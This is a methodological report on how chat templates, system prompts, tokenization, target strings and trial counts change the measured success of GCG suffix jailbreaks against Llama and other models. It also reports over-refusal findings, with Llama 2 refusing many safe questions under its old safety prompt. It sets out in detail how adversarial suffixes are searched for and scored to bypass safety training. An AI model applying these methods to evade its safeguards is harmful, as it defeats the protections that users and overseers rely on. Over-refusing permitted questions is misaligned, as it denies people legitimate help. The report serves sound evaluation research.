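# How chat templates, system prompts, tokenization and target strings change the measured success of suffix attacks

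## How a suffix attack is built and scored

A suffix attack is a way to get a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker appends a short string, usually one that reads as gibberish, to the unchanged request. A computer search finds this string by testing many candidates. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The search needs the model's weights, so researchers mostly run it on models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama family. They report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which a human or automatic judge decides that the attack worked.

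Papers use this percentage to rank attacks, models and defenses. It should depend on the attack and the model, but it also depends on four details of the setup: the chat template, the system prompt, the conversion between text and tokens, and the target string used in the search.

The field still builds on GCG, which dates from 2023. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, treats GCG as the canonical method and counts more than thirty methods derived from it. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists recent variants, some of which change the target or the starting point, while others change where the added tokens go. Its own method keeps the GCG-style optimizer but changes which suffixes the search carries forward. A setup detail that distorts measurements of GCG can therefore also distort measurements of many newer attacks.

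### From a typed question to the first token of the answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with an integer ID) and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Chat templates*, a Hugging Face guide, explains that a conversation with a chat model is still one sequence of tokens for the model to continue. The chat template is the fixed text and control tokens that wrap each message. The control tokens mark who is speaking and where a turn ends.

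Take a harmless question, "What is the capital of France?", which is also the worked example in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, and imagine that the developers have trained the model to refuse questions about geography. The chat software first puts the question into a list of messages, each with a role: system, user or assistant. The template turns the list into one long string. The tokenizer cuts that string into tokens and replaces each with its ID, and the model looks up a vector of numbers (an embedding) for each ID and computes from there. With a suffix attack under way, the input to Llama 3.1 has these parts, in this order:

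| Part | Contents in the example | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Two lines of dates, then "You are a helpful assistant", with control tokens around them | The developer, or the template's default |
| Request | "What is the capital of France?", after a header that marks the user's turn | The user |
| Suffix | Twenty tokens, at the start of the search just twenty exclamation marks | The attack |
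| Hinge | A token that ends the user's turn, then a header that marks the assistant's turn | The template |
| Target string | "Sure, here is the capital of France" | The researcher chooses it; the model has to generate it |

The input stops after the fourth row. A Llama 3 prompt always ends with the assistant header, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and the next token is the first token of the answer. Hugging Face warns that without such tokens, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

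Chat formats differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but the first marks the start and end of each user message, while the second puts a role token before each speaker. Meta's documentation shows that Llama 2's optional system prompt goes inside the first user turn, between separate markers. Llama 3.1 gives the system prompt its own turn, so leaving it out is a different edit on each of these two models. A smaller problem is that some templates insert the current date automatically. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of experiment, warns that the same code can then behave differently on different days.

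A chat user controls only the request and whatever follows it in the same message. *AdversariaLLM* points out that hosted models accept text, not token IDs, so a search over token IDs can end on a sequence that no typed text would produce.

### The loss

The search needs a number to push down. Write s for the suffix, C(s) for the complete input in the table's first four rows, and t₁, …, t_H for the tokens of the target string. The GCG loss is the negative log-probability of the target given that input:

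L(s) = −[ log p(t₁ | C(s)) + log p(t₂ | C(s), t₁) + … + log p(t_H | C(s), t₁, …, t_H₋₁) ]

Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it. The whole string then has probability 0.36, and the loss is about 1.02 (using natural logarithms). If the first probability fell to 0.01 and the others stayed the same, the loss would rise to about 4.93. Because one unlikely token can dominate the loss, it matters a lot whether the target begins the way the model's responses usually do, including whether it starts with a space.

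*Claudini* writes the same loss as conditioned on the system prompt, template, request and suffix. The setup is therefore part of the function that the search minimizes, so changing the template changes the best suffix. The researcher also needs a setup to test the finished suffix, and it may not match the one used in the search.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting "Sure, here is …" rather than the harmful content itself. Any full answer would be only one of many acceptable ones, and perhaps one that the model is unlikely to give. It would also fit only one request, whereas they wanted suffixes that work on many. They expected that a model that began by agreeing would usually go on to comply. The target also repeats the request because, if it were only "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

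Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a model can produce the entire target and then "recover" with a safe answer. The loss is only a proxy for success, so the scoring has to check separately whether the attack succeeded.

### One step of the search

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist single-token changes to the suffix, then tests some of them by running the model on them. Testing every possible change would take far too many trials. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and twenty positions, choosing a single change would take 640,000. With Zou and colleagues' settings, one step runs as follows.

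1. The program computes the loss of the current suffix and, by one backward pass through the model, its gradient with respect to the "one-hot" vector at each suffix position (a vector with a one in the slot for the current token and zeros elsewhere). The result is a rough linear estimate of how the loss would change if any other token stood there.
2. At each position it keeps the k = 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. Twenty positions give a pool of 5,120 possible swaps.
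3. It builds 512 candidate suffixes. For each one it copies the current suffix, picks a position at random, and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs all 512 candidates through the model to get their exact losses.
5. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current suffix, and the next step begins.

The fourth stage takes most of the computation and, in its inventors' view, accounts for much of the method's success. The lecture slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, advise against trusting the gradient approximation too much and recommend fully evaluating many replacements at all positions. An older method, AutoPrompt, is nearly identical to GCG but picks one position in advance at each step. With the same number of candidates per step, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, output an exact target string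 in 25% of cases, against 88% for GCG. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) still uses the same loss and candidate evaluation, but predicts the gradient instead of computing it.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps per request, which Beyer and colleagues count as 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reports two to four hours per request on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. Many papers test on only 50 or 100 requests because the attack takes so much computation.

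"Default settings" can mean different things in different implementations. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a widely used implementation, keeps the 512 candidates and k = 256 but stops after 250 steps and starts from twenty copies of the letter x. It also applies a round-trip check by default, decoding each candidate to text, re-encoding it, and discarding the candidate if the tokens have changed.

In step 5, Zou and colleagues' published algorithm takes the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix. The loss can therefore go up, and the last suffix may not have the lowest loss. *nanoGCG* returns the string with the lowest loss along with the strings and losses from every step, so the user still has to decide which of them to score.

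### Three success rates from one run

The answers must then be judged, which early work often did by searching them for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 of these, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", and counts an attack as successful if none of them appears in the output. This test can count nonsense as a success, and it counts a fully compliant answer as a failure if the answer contains the word "illegal". Later work relies more on language models as judges, though *SlotGCG* (2026) still applies a refusal-phrase check as its first test.

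Even with a perfect judge, "success rate" can refer to different quantities. Single-trial ASR tests only the final suffix the search returns. Many-trial ASR counts a request as broken if any suffix tried during the search worked. The verbatim-target rate is the share of requests on which the model output the target string word for word, whether or not the response was harmful. Sitawarin and colleagues call this rate ASR_S and use ASR_H for the share on which human readers found the response harmful.

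To see how far these can drift apart, return to the imaginary model that refuses geography. A researcher runs GCG once on each of ten geography questions, with these invented results:

| Questions | What happened | Single-trial | Many-trial | Verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The final suffix works, and the answer opens with the exact target | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | The final suffix works, but the answer opens "Here's the capital" | yes | yes | no |
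| 3 | The final suffix fails; a suffix from an earlier step worked, with an opening of its own | no | yes | no |
| 1 | The model outputs the target, then declines to name the city; no other suffix worked | no | no | yes |
| 1 | Every suffix meets a refusal | no | no | no |

The single-trial ASR is 50%, the many-trial ASR is 80%, and the verbatim-target rate is 40%. All three are correct, and a paper could report any of them as "ASR".

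The gap can be wider in practice. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, a commercial model from late 2023, Sitawarin and colleagues measured 12% success by the verbatim criterion and 74% by human judgment for the same attack on the same 50 requests. Only 6 of the 37 successful jailbreaks repeated the target string. The others used a contraction ("here's" for "here is"), followed "Sure" with a different phrase, or began directly with the requested content. For the human-judged figure, the researchers also counted harmful responses from any step of the search, so the 74% reflects many attempts per request.

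Many-trial scores are also less reliable because each extra trial gives the judge another chance to err. If a judge mistook 1% of refusals for successes, with independent errors, 250 trials on a model that always refused would produce at least one false success for about 92% of requests. Successive GCG suffixes differ by a single token, so the judge's errors on them surely overlap and the true inflation is smaller, but these errors always push the score up. Beyer and colleagues ask researchers to report the two kinds of attack separately and to check many-trial successes by hand.

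### Setup confounds

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that compared GCG with an attack that only varies the model's sampling settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for the other attack. The study generated one response per request for GCG, using the last suffix, but 392 for the other attack, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 0.98. Some of the 58-point gap may reflect a real difference between the attacks, but these figures are not enough to tell how much. The paper likens this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

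This report uses "setup confound" to mean a difference in experimental setup that changes the success rate and that a reader can mistake for a difference between attacks, models or defenses. Examples include differences in the number of trials and the judge. Differences in chat templates, system prompts, tokenization and target strings are harder to spot because these details often appear in the code but not in the paper. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, the configuration of the system under test includes the system prompt, temperature and decoding method. Strictly speaking, two laboratories that attack "Llama 2" with different system prompts have therefore attacked two different systems.

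Gaps between measured success rates can also arise by chance, which is worth considering before attributing them to a detail of the setup. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. With 50 requests at the same success rate, the margin is about plus or minus 14 points. A five-point difference between two setups on samples of this size is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

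When differences in measured success are too large to be chance, a mistake in any of the four details could be making the attack look stronger or weaker than it is. A badly chosen target string should make the attack look weaker, and the model safer, because the search optimizes for an opening that the model would hardly ever produce. A faulty conversion between tokens and text can make the attack look stronger by counting successes that rely on control tokens or other sequences no user could enter. The effects of the chat template and the system prompt are harder to predict because each changes both how likely the model is to refuse and how difficult the search is, and these changes may work in opposite directions.

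## Published results compared: one attack, one model, different setups

Several papers report results for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023. Their setups differ, so comparing their results gives some evidence of how much the setup matters. This evidence is only observational because the papers differ in many ways at once, some of them unreported. The comparison can suggest where differences in setup may be confounding the results, but it cannot measure their effect.

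### The original numbers

Zou and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B in two ways. They searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests. They also searched for one shared suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. GCG and the older AutoPrompt had these success rates:

| Model | Method | Separate suffix for each of 100 requests | Shared suffix, on the 25 requests used in the search | Shared suffix, on 100 new requests |
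|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |

Sitawarin and colleagues call the GCG result on Llama 2 counter-intuitive, because a suffix that has to work on 25 requests should be harder to find than a suffix that has to work on one. Both searches had twenty tokens to change, so every single-request search could also have found the shared suffix. That suffix worked on 84 of 100 new requests, so working suffixes must exist for at least that many. The single-request searches presumably missed many of these, and their 56% success rate reflects the limits of the search more than the model's resistance to attack.

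The 28-point gap is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of requests, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16 to 40 points. But that interval doesn't account for variation between runs of the search. The 84% comes from a single suffix, and another run might have ended on a much worse one.

Besides using more requests, the joint search clips each request's gradient to the same length before summing them. It starts with one request and adds another only once the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. It also scores every candidate on all the requests added so far, so a step with all 25 takes 12,800 forward passes, compared with 512 for a single request. Running the single-request search for longer does not seem to help. In Sitawarin and colleagues' runs on Llama 2, GCG reached 56% at 500 steps and was still at 56% at 1,000.

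The starting point of the search may matter more. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports a 50% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat for a hand-written prompt plus a suffix found by random search. The rate rose to 100% when the searches for harder requests started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. GCG's joint search similarly carries progress from one request to the next. This comparison is only suggestive, because the random-search attack uses no gradients and relies heavily on its hand-written prompt. The explanation also fits poorly with AutoPrompt's results on Llama 2, which were slightly worse with a shared suffix than with separate ones.

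The target string may also explain the difference. Zou and colleagues give the general target as "Sure, here is", but their example for the joint search begins "Sure, here's". If the code differed in the same way, the two searches used different targets, though the paper's wording may just be loose. Sitawarin and colleagues did find that the target's first token accounts for much of GCG's difficulty with Llama 2.

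Three different success rates can be cited for GCG on Llama 2. The overview in the original paper gives 88%, or 22 of the 25 requests used to optimize the suffix. The lecture slides by Wang and colleagues show 56% and 84%. A new attack that succeeds on 70% of requests is clearly better than GCG if the baseline is 56%, but clearly worse if it is 84% or 88%.

### The system prompt that Meta withdrew

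Zou and colleagues write that they kept the default conversation template without modifications, but their account of the experiment does not include its text. The paper illustrates the input with a one-line system prompt calling for "helpful and not harmful responses", while the slides use a line calling only for "helpful answers". Both lines are simplifications, and the paper notes that the details depend on the chat program, so neither shows what Llama 2 received.

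Meta's default system prompt at the time was about eighty words long, and Andriushchenko and colleagues reprint it. It instructs the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, to produce no harmful, unethical, toxic, dangerous or illegal content, and to give unbiased, positive answers. The last two sentences instruct it to explain when a question makes no sense and not to give false information when it does not know the answer.

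This prompt soon drew complaints that it made the model refuse harmless questions. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and read the answers by hand. Llama-2-70B-Chat refused 38% of them outright and another 21.6% in part with the original system prompt, compared with 14% and 15.6% without it. The model was still overcautious without the prompt (it declined to help a user beat a partner at checkers), so training accounts for some of the refusals. These results show that eighty words of default text can greatly change how often a model refuses, but they cover safe questions put to the largest Llama 2 model and can't be converted into a success rate for attacks on the smallest.

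According to a copy of Meta's notice on OpenI, a Chinese code-hosting platform, the company then removed the system prompt as the default to reduce false refusals, which it said could come from overly broad instructions to be cautious. It kept the prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment. Röttger and colleagues say Meta made the change in response to an early version of their paper and other criticism. In their revised version, which cites model rankings from December 2023, they describe running without a system prompt as the recommended default.

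Meta announced in the same notice that its updated scripts also removed from user text the special strings that mark system prompts and instructions. People had typed these strings to get around the model's safeguards. A researcher who switched to the new scripts therefore changed two of the four details at once, perhaps without noticing either.

Mistral moved in the opposite direction at about the same time. After Röttger and colleagues showed the company unsafe answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no system prompt, it responded with a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated and added an optional "guardrail" prompt. With that prompt, the model outright refused 9.6% of the safe questions, up from 0.8% without it. A comparison of "default" Llama 2 with "default" Mistral therefore depends on the date as well as the models.

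### What "default" means in later papers

Andriushchenko and colleagues state that they use default system prompts except in some experiments on Claude. For Llama 2, they use the long safety prompt because, they say, it makes the model more resistant to jailbreaks. They use the same text for Llama 3. By then Meta no longer recommended this prompt as the default. If anything, their choice makes the attack harder, and they print the text so readers can see what they used. Even with this prompt, their strongest attack on Llama 2 succeeded on every request, though that success rate doesn't measure how much the prompt slowed the attack.

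Sitawarin and colleagues also wrote in February 2024 that they used "the default system prompt", to be consistent with earlier work. That could mean the long prompt, which was the default when GCG came out, or no prompt, which was Meta's default when they wrote. They did warn about this kind of problem in the work of another group, which had used an unpublished system message that made Llama 2 more likely to agree.

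Researchers often take their chat templates from a library instead of writing them by hand. A common choice is FastChat, an open-source package with templates for dozens of chat models. In a copy of its template file from June 2024, stored on Hugging Face, the Llama 2 entry has a place for a system message but no text in it. Anyone who used that file without adding a message would have run Llama 2 without the long prompt. This copy doesn't show what FastChat supplied in 2023, when Zou and colleagues ran their experiments. If a paper names FastChat but not the version, readers can't tell from that which system prompt the model received.

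The same file shows that using each model's default template does not treat the models equally. The entry for MosaicML's MPT-7B-Chat includes a sentence about refusing to do anything harmful to the user, while the entry for the larger MPT-30B-Chat asks only for helpful and honest answers. An experimenter who attacked both models with these defaults and found the smaller one harder to break could easily attribute to training a difference caused by the prompt.

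### The results side by side

The table below lists the GCG results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Not stated" means the paper's description of the experiment omits the detail, though an appendix or the released code may include it. Andriushchenko and colleagues quote the figure in the last row from a 2023 paper by Chao and colleagues, without giving the details of the setup.

| Source | Template | System prompt | Target string | Round-trip check | Metric | Requests | ASR |
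|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, separate suffixes | "Default" | Not stated | "Sure, here is" plus the request | Not stated | Reasonable attempt to comply | 100 | 56% |
| Zou and colleagues, shared suffix | "Default" | Not stated | "Sure, here's" plus the request, in the example given | Not stated | Reasonable attempt to comply | 100 new ones | 84% |
| Zou and colleagues, exact strings | "Default" | Not stated | A fixed harmful sentence | Not stated | Exact output | 100 strings | 57% |
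| Sitawarin and colleagues | Not stated | "Default", text not stated | "Sure, here is" plus the request | Not stated | Verbatim-target rate | 50 | 56% |
| Chao and colleagues, quoted by Andriushchenko and colleagues | Not quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted | GPT-4 as judge | 50 | 54% |

Apart from the rate for the shared suffix, the rates are close, at 56%, 56% and 54%, but they are based on different metrics. On a set of 50 requests, the difference between 54% and 56% is a single request. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues' 56% is a verbatim-target rate. The Sitawarin paper nonetheless presents its 56% beside the original 56% as if one confirmed the other.

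The results on Vicuna-7B show why this agreement is suspicious. Zou and colleagues report 99% success on that model when counting attempts to comply, while Sitawarin and colleagues report 86% when counting verbatim targets. A gap in this direction is expected, because a model can comply without using the exact words. The same effect appears on Llama 2, where Sitawarin and colleagues scored three versions of their own black-box attacks by both human judgment and verbatim match. The rate of harmful answers found by human readers was 6 to 16 percentage points higher than the verbatim match rate.

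So if the two papers had used the same setup on Llama 2, the verbatim rate would probably have been lower than the original 56%. Something may have raised it, and a missing system prompt is an obvious possible cause. If, for example, verbatim scoring lowered the rate by ten points and dropping the long system prompt raised it by ten, two laboratories would publish the same number despite measuring success differently and configuring the model differently. With only 50 requests, chance could also produce the same number. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

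The "exact strings" row covers a different task. The optimized tokens were the whole user message, with no request before them, and the aim was to make the model output a given harmful sentence of 3 to 44 tokens. The paper's table and the slides give 57% for this, while one passage of the paper's text gives 55%. Similarly, Andriushchenko and colleagues give 50% in a table and 48% in the text for the same random-search result. Because figures for one result can differ this much within a paper, differences of this size between papers are not worth explaining.

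Even the original paper's metric is somewhat unclear. Zou and colleagues describe judging whether the model tried to carry out the request, and say that this may involve a human. But Sitawarin and colleagues say the paper checked answers against predefined strings, and Andriushchenko and colleagues refer to its "rule-based judge". The choice matters for borderline answers. Sitawarin and colleagues saw Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 agree to a dangerous request and then supply an ordinary food recipe. They did not count this as harmful, but a search for refusal phrases might well count it as a successful attack.

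The studies also tested different requests. Zou and colleagues used the first 100 in their benchmark, AdvBench. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 that earlier researchers had drawn from it at random, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 that Chao and colleagues had selected to be distinct and diverse. If a benchmark contains many near-copies of one easy request, removing the copies will make the same attack look weaker.

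Search budget can affect measured success more than the setup differences above. Andriushchenko and colleagues list, for comparison, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests persuasively. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 92% of requests with ten restarts and 46% with one. This gap is larger than any in the table above and comes from the number of attempts alone. The random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues could take up to 10,000 iterations and ten restarts per request, compared with 500 steps for the original GCG.

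These differences are hardest to see when a paper collects results from several others in one table. Andriushchenko and colleagues list GCG's success rate as 54% on the 7B version of Llama 2, 30% on the 13B version and 38% on the 70B version. According to a note under the table, the 7B figure comes from Chao and colleagues and the other two come from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark with its own requests and its own judge. The drop from 54% to 30% coincides with the change of source, so it may reflect the different setups rather than a weaker 7B model. Only the 13B and 70B figures share a source, and between those two the larger model is easier to break.

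Naming the software, its version and any changed settings would remove some of the uncertainty. For example, if a paper reports using Gray Swan AI's nanoGCG with default settings, readers know that the search included a round-trip check. They would still need to be told the system prompt, because for Llama 2 the word "default" does not identify it.

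## Controlled experiments on the chat template and system prompt

In March 2025, Beyer and colleagues tested how much individual setup details affect the measured success of GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They started from a reference setup, changed one setting per run, and kept the rest fixed.

### One change at a time on Llama 3.1

Every run attacked the first 100 requests in HarmBench for 250 steps, with 512 candidate suffixes per step. The researchers judged the suffix at each step, so the results are many-trial success rates. The reference setup used Meta's recommended template, with its system message, and 16-bit model weights.

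| Setup | Many-trial ASR | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (Meta's template) | 77% | |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% | +8 points |
| Weights rounded to 8-bit integers | 71% | −6 points |
| No system message | 47% | −30 points |

Two further runs changed only which tokens the search could use, and both ended within four points of the reference. Beyer and colleagues describe all of these setups as honest best efforts a researcher might make. Someone who took the template from Hugging Face's software instead of Meta's documentation would have no reason to suspect the choice mattered.

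The paper is inconsistent about which token filter the 85% run used. Its table lists the same strict filter as in the reference run, which would make the template the only change. According to the text, however, the run combined Hugging Face's template with the standard filter from the official GCG code, which would change both. An appendix treats the template and filter changes as separate runs, which supports the table. The discrepancy probably matters little, since switching the filter alone moved the success rate by one point.

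The 8-bit model's success rate is six points below the reference. The text also describes it as "14% lower", but that figure compares it with the 85% run.

Beyer and colleagues do not explain how the two templates differ, so their experiment can show that the choice of template might matter, but not which words or control tokens are responsible.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

A standard test for the difference between two success rates treats each run as an independent sample of requests. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, p for their average, and n for the number of requests in each run:

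z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

If the two setups were equally vulnerable, z would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. For 85% against 77%, the average is 0.81, the denominator is 0.055, and z is about 1.4. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The evidence for the six-point drop with 8-bit weights is weaker, with z at about 1.0. Only the system message has a clear effect. For that comparison, 77% against 47%, z is about 4.4, and chance would produce such a gap about once in 80,000 tries.

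In an appendix, Beyer and colleagues run the same test on another group's comparison of two commercial models. They estimate from a figure that OpenAI's o1 handled 232 of 250 safe questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222, and find that o1's lead could easily be due to chance. They do not report the test for their own GCG runs, where they stress that success varied between 71% and 85% among the five setups with a system message. Comparing those two extremes gives a z of 2.4, but this overstates the evidence for a real difference, because the highest and lowest of five results are likely to be far apart by chance. If all five setups had a true success rate of 77%, and each run used its own random sample of 100 requests, the best and worst results would be about ten points apart on average.

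The z test also ignores something useful: every run attacked the same 100 requests. A better test would count the requests that changed outcome between two setups. Consider two extreme cases that both fit the totals of 77 and 85:

- Every request that broke under Meta's template also broke under Hugging Face's, and eight more broke only under the latter. All eight changes go the same way. With fair coin flips, eight matching results in a row have a probability of 1 in 128, so this would be good evidence that the template matters.
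- Hugging Face's template broke 23 requests that Meta's did not, and Meta's broke 15 that Hugging Face's did not. Coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 23 to 15 about a quarter of the time, so this would be hardly any evidence at all.

The paper reports only totals, which can't distinguish these cases. A list of the requests on which the attack succeeded in each run would settle the question and be easy to publish. The conclusion about the system message holds without that list. Even in the least favorable case, the attack would have succeeded on 53 requests only with the message and on 23 only without it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

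Neither test accounts for variation between runs of the search, and the paper reports only a single run of each setup. This variation is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap, but it could explain an eight-point gap.

### Why removing the message might lower success

Removing the system prompt from Llama 3.1 cut the attack success rate by 30 points. Many researchers would expect the rate to rise, largely because Llama 2's long safety prompt made that model refuse more. They will therefore tend to assume that an attack on Llama "without the system prompt" was easier.

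The Llama 3.1 message shown earlier has little in common with Llama 2's safety prompt. Apart from two dates, it contains only "You are a helpful assistant". Beyer and colleagues link to Meta's documentation for the template but do not print the message they used. If they used this message, it contained no safety instruction whose removal could have helped the attack.

That explains why success did not rise, but not why it fell. Calling the model a helpful assistant may make it more willing to answer. The format may also matter, because removing the message deletes the control tokens around it, and the conversation then begins in a way the model may rarely have seen in training. The search might also have become harder, for example because the model became less likely to open its answers with "Sure".

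The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the system message was missing both when GCG searched for the suffixes and when the researchers scored them. Two extra runs would help. One would score the suffixes found with the message after removing it, to show how much of the drop comes from the model's answers and how much from the search. The other would keep the system turn but leave it empty, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the format.

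### Safety instructions and friendly instructions

Other researchers have compared system prompts on Llama 2, mostly with attacks other than GCG. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, trained a language model to write readable suffixes and tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without Meta's old safety prompt. They allowed ten suffixes per request and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. The success rate was 10.6% with an empty system prompt and 5.8% with the safety prompt. The difference is in the expected direction, but the test set was only a fifth of AdvBench's 520 requests, so these rates represent 11 and 6 requests (z = 1.3). The attack rarely worked under either condition, so the safety prompt could not have lowered the success rate by much.

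*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) makes a larger comparison, across GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Its attack, GPTFuzzer, rewrites whole jailbreak prompts instead of adding an optimized suffix. The study compared a short system message, a long one, and none. The short message is the friendly first sentence of Llama 2's safety prompt, "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant". The long message is the restrictive part of the same prompt, which begins with the ban on harmful content.

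For each model and condition, the researchers collected 300 jailbreak prompts that worked, then tried them under the other two conditions. The results for the two Llama 2 chat models were:

| Model | Prompts collected with | Success with no message | Success with short message | Success with long message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Short message | 57.7% | | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Long message | 36.3% | 34.3% | |
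| Llama-2-7B-Chat | No message | | 31.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Short message | 89.3% | | 57.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Long message | 67.7% | 97.0% | |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | No message | | 91.7% | 32.7% |

The blank cells are conditions in which the prompts had already worked, so their values would be close to 100% by construction. The fair comparison in each row is between the two filled cells.

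The restrictive part lowered success in every row where it appears, by 24 to 59 points. The friendly part had almost no effect on the 7B model. On the 13B model it raised success from 67.7% to 97.0%, the same direction and nearly the same size as the effect on Llama 3.1. (The study's text attributes these two figures to the prompts collected with no message, but only the table's placement fits the design.)

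The same comparison on the base version of the 13B model, which has had no safety training, gave 48.3% with no message and 66.0% with the short, friendly one. Because this model never learned to refuse, the message probably helped in some way other than weakening refusals, perhaps by making the model answer questions as an assistant would instead of just continuing the text. Part of the effect on chat models could have the same cause.

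Some models react differently. On GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version), the short message lowered success slightly, from 91.0% to 83.6%. On Vicuna-13B, success stayed between 93% and 98% whatever the message, so an experiment on Vicuna alone would suggest that system prompts don't matter.

The study also concludes that rewording a message without changing its meaning greatly changes the success rate, but the design of this test is weaker. The researchers took only the prompts that had worked under each message and tried them again under a reworded version. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 65.7% still worked with the reworded short message and 29.3% with the reworded long one. But if the model's answers vary from one try to the next, some of these prompts would fail on a second try even with the original wording. Without that second try as a baseline, the drop can't be attributed to the rewording.

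### Ordinary role prompts

Most system prompts in real products tell the model to act as a tutor, an editor or a support agent, rather than giving it safety instructions or general encouragement. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared three kinds of attack against seven open models in their default configuration. They then replaced the system prompt with one of five personality descriptions, based on the "Big Five" traits from psychology, without changing the attacks. They tested each condition on 50 AdvBench requests. Without an attack, the models refused every request under every prompt.

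The attack closest to GCG was the random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues. It had these success rates:

| Model | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |

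The success rate rose by 56 points on one model and fell by 52 on another. No personality description consistently raised or lowered it across models. The conscientious description, which mentions self-discipline and caution, produced the largest rise on Llama-2-7B and made almost no difference on Llama 3.1. Results for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B stayed between 90% and 100% throughout.

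Prompts written by real users had effects just as large. Across 15 role prompts from a public collection, attack success on the 7B Llama 2 model ranged from 10% for an executive assistant to 86% for a creative writing coach. On the 13B model, it ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor.

The rise on Llama-2-7B is hard to interpret for several reasons. First, it is unclear what the default prompt was. Park and colleagues do not print the default prompts, but they write that they followed each attack's official settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues used Meta's long safety prompt for Llama 2. If the default condition contained that prompt, every persona run also removed the safety instructions, and the rise from 2% to 58% would partly come from removing them. If the default was an empty prompt, the persona caused the whole rise. All 15 role prompts raised success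 on this model, as one would expect if each had replaced a safety prompt, but this does not prove that the default contained one.

The rise also depends on the requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, the conscientious prompt raised success from 1.5% to 53.9%. On two other benchmarks, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, the attack never succeeded against Llama-2-7B under any prompt. The fall on Llama 3.1 was more consistent across benchmarks. The extraverted prompt lowered success from 97% to 69% on MaliciousInstruct and from 90% to 60% on JailbreakBench.

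Finally, the researchers always took the model's most probable next token, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, the default success rate on Llama-2-7B was 20% instead of 2%, and the differences between personas were smaller. The effect of the system prompt therefore also depends on the sampling temperature, another setting that papers often leave out.

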